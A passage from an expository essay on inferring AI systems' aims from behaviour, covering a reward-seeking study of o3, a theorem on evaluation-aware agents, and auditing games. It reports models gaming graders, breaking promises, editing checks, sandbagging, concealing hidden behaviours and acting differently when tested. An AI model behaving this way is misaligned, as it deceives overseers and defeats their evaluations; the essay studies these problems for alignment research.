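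The importance of the minus signs depends on how strongly one prefers simple explanations. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, and the signs take up ten bits, the starting odds are 1,024 to 1 against the reversed pair. But the reversed pair might be shorter in a programming language whose basic operation is to find the smallest number, so simplicity can settle the question only after one has chosen a language.

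Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. A weak assumption may be enough. For example, assuming that Ann usually gets what she wants rules out the second row.

The observer also does not always need a unique answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. A robot that estimates that tea is worth 10 to Ann and coffee 5 will make her tea, and so will one that estimates that they are worth 1 and 0.

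### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Even a tester who assumes that an agent is competent may be unable to tell which of two aims it has. This happens with language models trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's answers and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the model behaves identically in both cases. More of the same training cannot correct the difference, because both models score well.

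In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They wanted a test that did not rely on the reasoning models write before answering, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

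Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. As in the goggles test for apes, the two copies differed only in what they had learned beforehand.

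One style choice was between a loop, which builds a list step by step, and a *comprehension*, which builds it in one line. Suppose a model uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers when it believes that the grader wants them and users want loops, and in 20% when it believes the reverse. The gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences and about zero for a model that followed neither.

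Højmark and colleagues also calculated the gap in log-odds, which convert a rate *r* to ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to change. A rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70 on this scale, while a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41.

The documents had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models applied it to other parties too. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might copy the grader's style because it assumes that users like it. If the documents describe users as preferring the opposite, that assumption can't explain why the model copies the grader.

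The documents also never described models following anyone's preferences. If they had, the copies might simply have imitated those models.

### Why the beliefs come from training

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but Højmark and colleagues give two reasons against it. Some of the preferences are implausible, such as a decree from OpenAI's leadership about loops, and a model would probably not believe them if it read about them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

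A model shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that somebody is testing it. Højmark and colleagues give examples from trials in which the prompt stated the preferences. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples do not show how common such reasoning is. But if a model sides with users to please a grader, this test would classify it as serving users even though it is seeking reward.

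### Models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then measured each version's preferences among these three parties and a fictional European law, which they expected to have little influence.

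On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. Across four sets of tasks, the only exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three sets.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the measurement. The original model already tended to favour the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its new aim least well, though its gaps had at least moved towards users compared with the original model's. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. It also means the method is better at detecting a change in a model's aims than at identifying which party the model puts first.

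### Results for o3 and two other models

Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The gaps in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew over the run. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two.

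Next, they replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then cannot finish its work without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
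|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A model that served OpenAI's leadership would have broken fewer promises in the first condition, where the leadership wanted honesty, than in the second. The late version broke far more in the first. It was also much more sensitive than the early version to the grader's preferences on another task, in which it could falsify reports to regulators.

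The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made the model dishonest. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. The documents changed the late version by making it mostly keep its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested a copy with that belief might conclude that it was honest, even though its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

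They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to write programs that pass automatic checks. The training did not reward solving the problems properly, and both models learned to cheat by editing the checks. On short tasks involving a choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points before this training and 86 points after it in gpt-oss-120b, but rose only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing checks, so the models had apparently learned something more general than one way to cheat.

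The o3 results come from a single training run, but they are strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. Some of the documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias the gap for any one version. But this would not easily explain why the gap grew, because every version read the same documents.

### What the gap cannot separate

Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking *terminal* if a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and *instrumental* if it seeks approval as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing it. Both kinds of model follow the grader's preferences, so both have a large gap. They would behave differently if the grader could no longer affect any of the instrumental model's ultimate goals. Researchers could in principle try to teach a model that its scores no longer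 have consequences, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

The gap compares only the parties that the documents mention. A model might give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, than to the grader or users. It may also seek rewards when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

A small gap may mean that the model is not a reward-seeker, or that it failed to recall the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes answered direct questions about the preferences correctly but did not use this knowledge in more complex tasks. The team had to revise its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A large gap is therefore stronger evidence for reward-seeking than a small gap is against it.

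The method also assumes that the model is competent. The same results would fit a model that aims to avoid the grader's approval and always fails. Nobody takes this explanation seriously, but as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we need an assumption about the model to rule it out, because the data cannot.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what any behavioural test can establish about an agent that may recognise the test. He calls the test procedure an *evaluation regime*, E, and assumes that the tester can observe only a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the agent would behave in every possible interaction. The agent's policy, π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), gives the probability of each action, *a*, given the conversation so far, *h*, and any sign of a test, *z*.

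He calls an agent *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a sign that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The agent might just respond to a style of question that testers use more often than other people do, without thinking about tests at all. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the tester could observe.

The theorem has three assumptions:

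1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include agents that respond to signs of a test.
3. Two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the interactions the tester can observe, but different behaviour in others.

Therefore, no test within this regime can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the agent's answers, averaged over the signs the agent may have noticed. Under the third assumption, these probabilities are the same for both agents, so the likelihood ratio is always 1.

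The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Moore's counting machine satisfies it just by changing its behaviour after a thousand presses. The problem is worse in practice when the system can recognise tests. A tester who tries a greater variety of questions has a better chance of finding a fault that appears in some arbitrary situation, but more questions in the same recognisable style will never reveal a fault that appears only when nothing looks like a test.

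Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails around it, but in later use it has them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
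| Takes short cuts when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

He also trained a small language model to follow one harmless rule when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and a different rule when told that it was in normal use. Some people expect training to favour simpler policies that do not depend on such signs, and he offers the model as evidence against relying on that expectation. It shows that ordinary methods can produce a policy that depends on these signs when the training examples require it. It is much weaker evidence about how often such a policy arises when nobody is trying to create it.

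The theorem also sets a very strict standard of verification, under which the tester must single out one hypothesis from all the others. Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know that every remaining hypothesis is safe for that use. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour in tests implies deception or that tests are useless.

### How much a sign of testing can matter

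Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently an agent can behave in tests and in normal use. Let I be the *mutual information*, in natural-logarithm units, between what the agent sees and whether it is in a test. This measures how much one reveals about the other. If tests and normal use are equally common, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most √(2I).

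Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of normal conversations. Then I is about 0.02, and the rates of misbehaviour in the two settings can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. An agent that misbehaves exactly when the phrase is missing comes very close to this limit, because it misbehaves in 40% of tests and 60% of normal conversations. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would require I ≤ 0.00005.

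Testers can therefore improve a behavioural test by making it more like normal use. But to get a strong guarantee, they have to remove almost every clue that it is a test, and they may not know which clues a model can detect. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) warns that different policies may behave the same during evaluation as long as the interaction leaks information about whether it is a test.

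*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. A tester who sees only outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk if few tests are expected to meet the condition. For example, if one test in 10,000 meets it, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent tests will all miss it, and about a 0.005% chance that 100,000 will. If the model can recognise every test, the condition never occurs during testing, so no number of tests is enough.

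### Whether contrastive training escapes the theorem

Formally, the tests by Højmark and colleagues do not rule out every alternative, because they observed a finite number of outputs. One can describe a model that would give the same outputs in all their tests and behave differently elsewhere. Such a model would have to act like a reward-seeker, or like a model that serves its developers, even after training had changed its beliefs.

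But the theorem applies to one evaluation regime at a time, and contrastive training creates a new one. Two models may be indistinguishable in ordinary tests, where the grader and the developers agree, and still respond differently once they believe that the grader and the developers disagree. The third assumption then holds for these models in the ordinary tests but not in the new ones. Similarly, in the study of memory, new experiments distinguished searches that Sternberg's experiment could not tell apart.

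The method is only partly behavioural, because the tester reads only outputs but has to change the model's weights, which most users of a commercial model cannot do. Unlike most internal interventions, it does not require the tester to know which weights hold the belief. Højmark and colleagues draw conclusions about the original model from altered copies, so they have to assume that the training changes the intended beliefs and little else. They did not broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated tasks.

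A simple reward-seeker may reveal itself even if it recognises the test. If it believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and realises that someone is grading its code, it has more reason to use them. The method is more likely to fail with a model that works out what the experiment is for. Such a model might notice that its belief about the grader is false, or suspect that the real grader will penalise reward-seeking, and so write what the users want.

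Højmark and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting the beliefs they had given it. This is some evidence that the method works on current models, although a model might have doubts without expressing them. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

Santos-Grueiro recommends recording a model's internal activity as well as its outputs, but researchers would still have to know which internal difference reveals an aim. Intervening on a component can show that it controls a behaviour, but Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that nobody has established which internal features correspond to good behaviour in every situation.

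### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well such methods work with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a secret aim or habit and another team investigates it without knowing what the secret is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model in 2025 discovered the hidden aim.

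A later game was much harder for the investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on certain tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. The investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity, but at first could not train them.

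They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. Measurements of internal activity were more useful than transcripts and correctly suggested deception in one model, but the odd habits caused false alarms here too.

The investigators got two of the five right once they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved a model that was not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back. The game involved too few models, and only one team of investigators, to give a general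 rate of detection. Models trained to underperform may also be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own aims.

Human investigators cannot play the same game twice because they learn the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They ran it 16 times on each of 56 models with each set of tools. The models had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess. After each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

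| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| A change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

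The three best tools record only outputs, although they require more control than a chat window gives. All three used varied prompts written by a second AI model. When the investigating agent had to write its own prompts, its success rate was no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three or four points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

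One hidden behaviour resembled the kind Santos-Grueiro describes. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher, and internal tools did not help. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried different employers and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It could identify the condition from outputs alone once it had a way to discover which inputs to try.

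The agent often failed to use the internal evidence it had, so these results do not show that such evidence is uninformative. In models that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, an internal tool detected features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not guess the behaviour. The change meant to promote honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

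Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. The tool that gave models text to continue succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but did much worse on the others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that how researchers train such models strongly affects what internal methods can reveal about them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will help find those that arise naturally. An aim acquired gradually over a long course of training might leave fewer traces than one added at the end.
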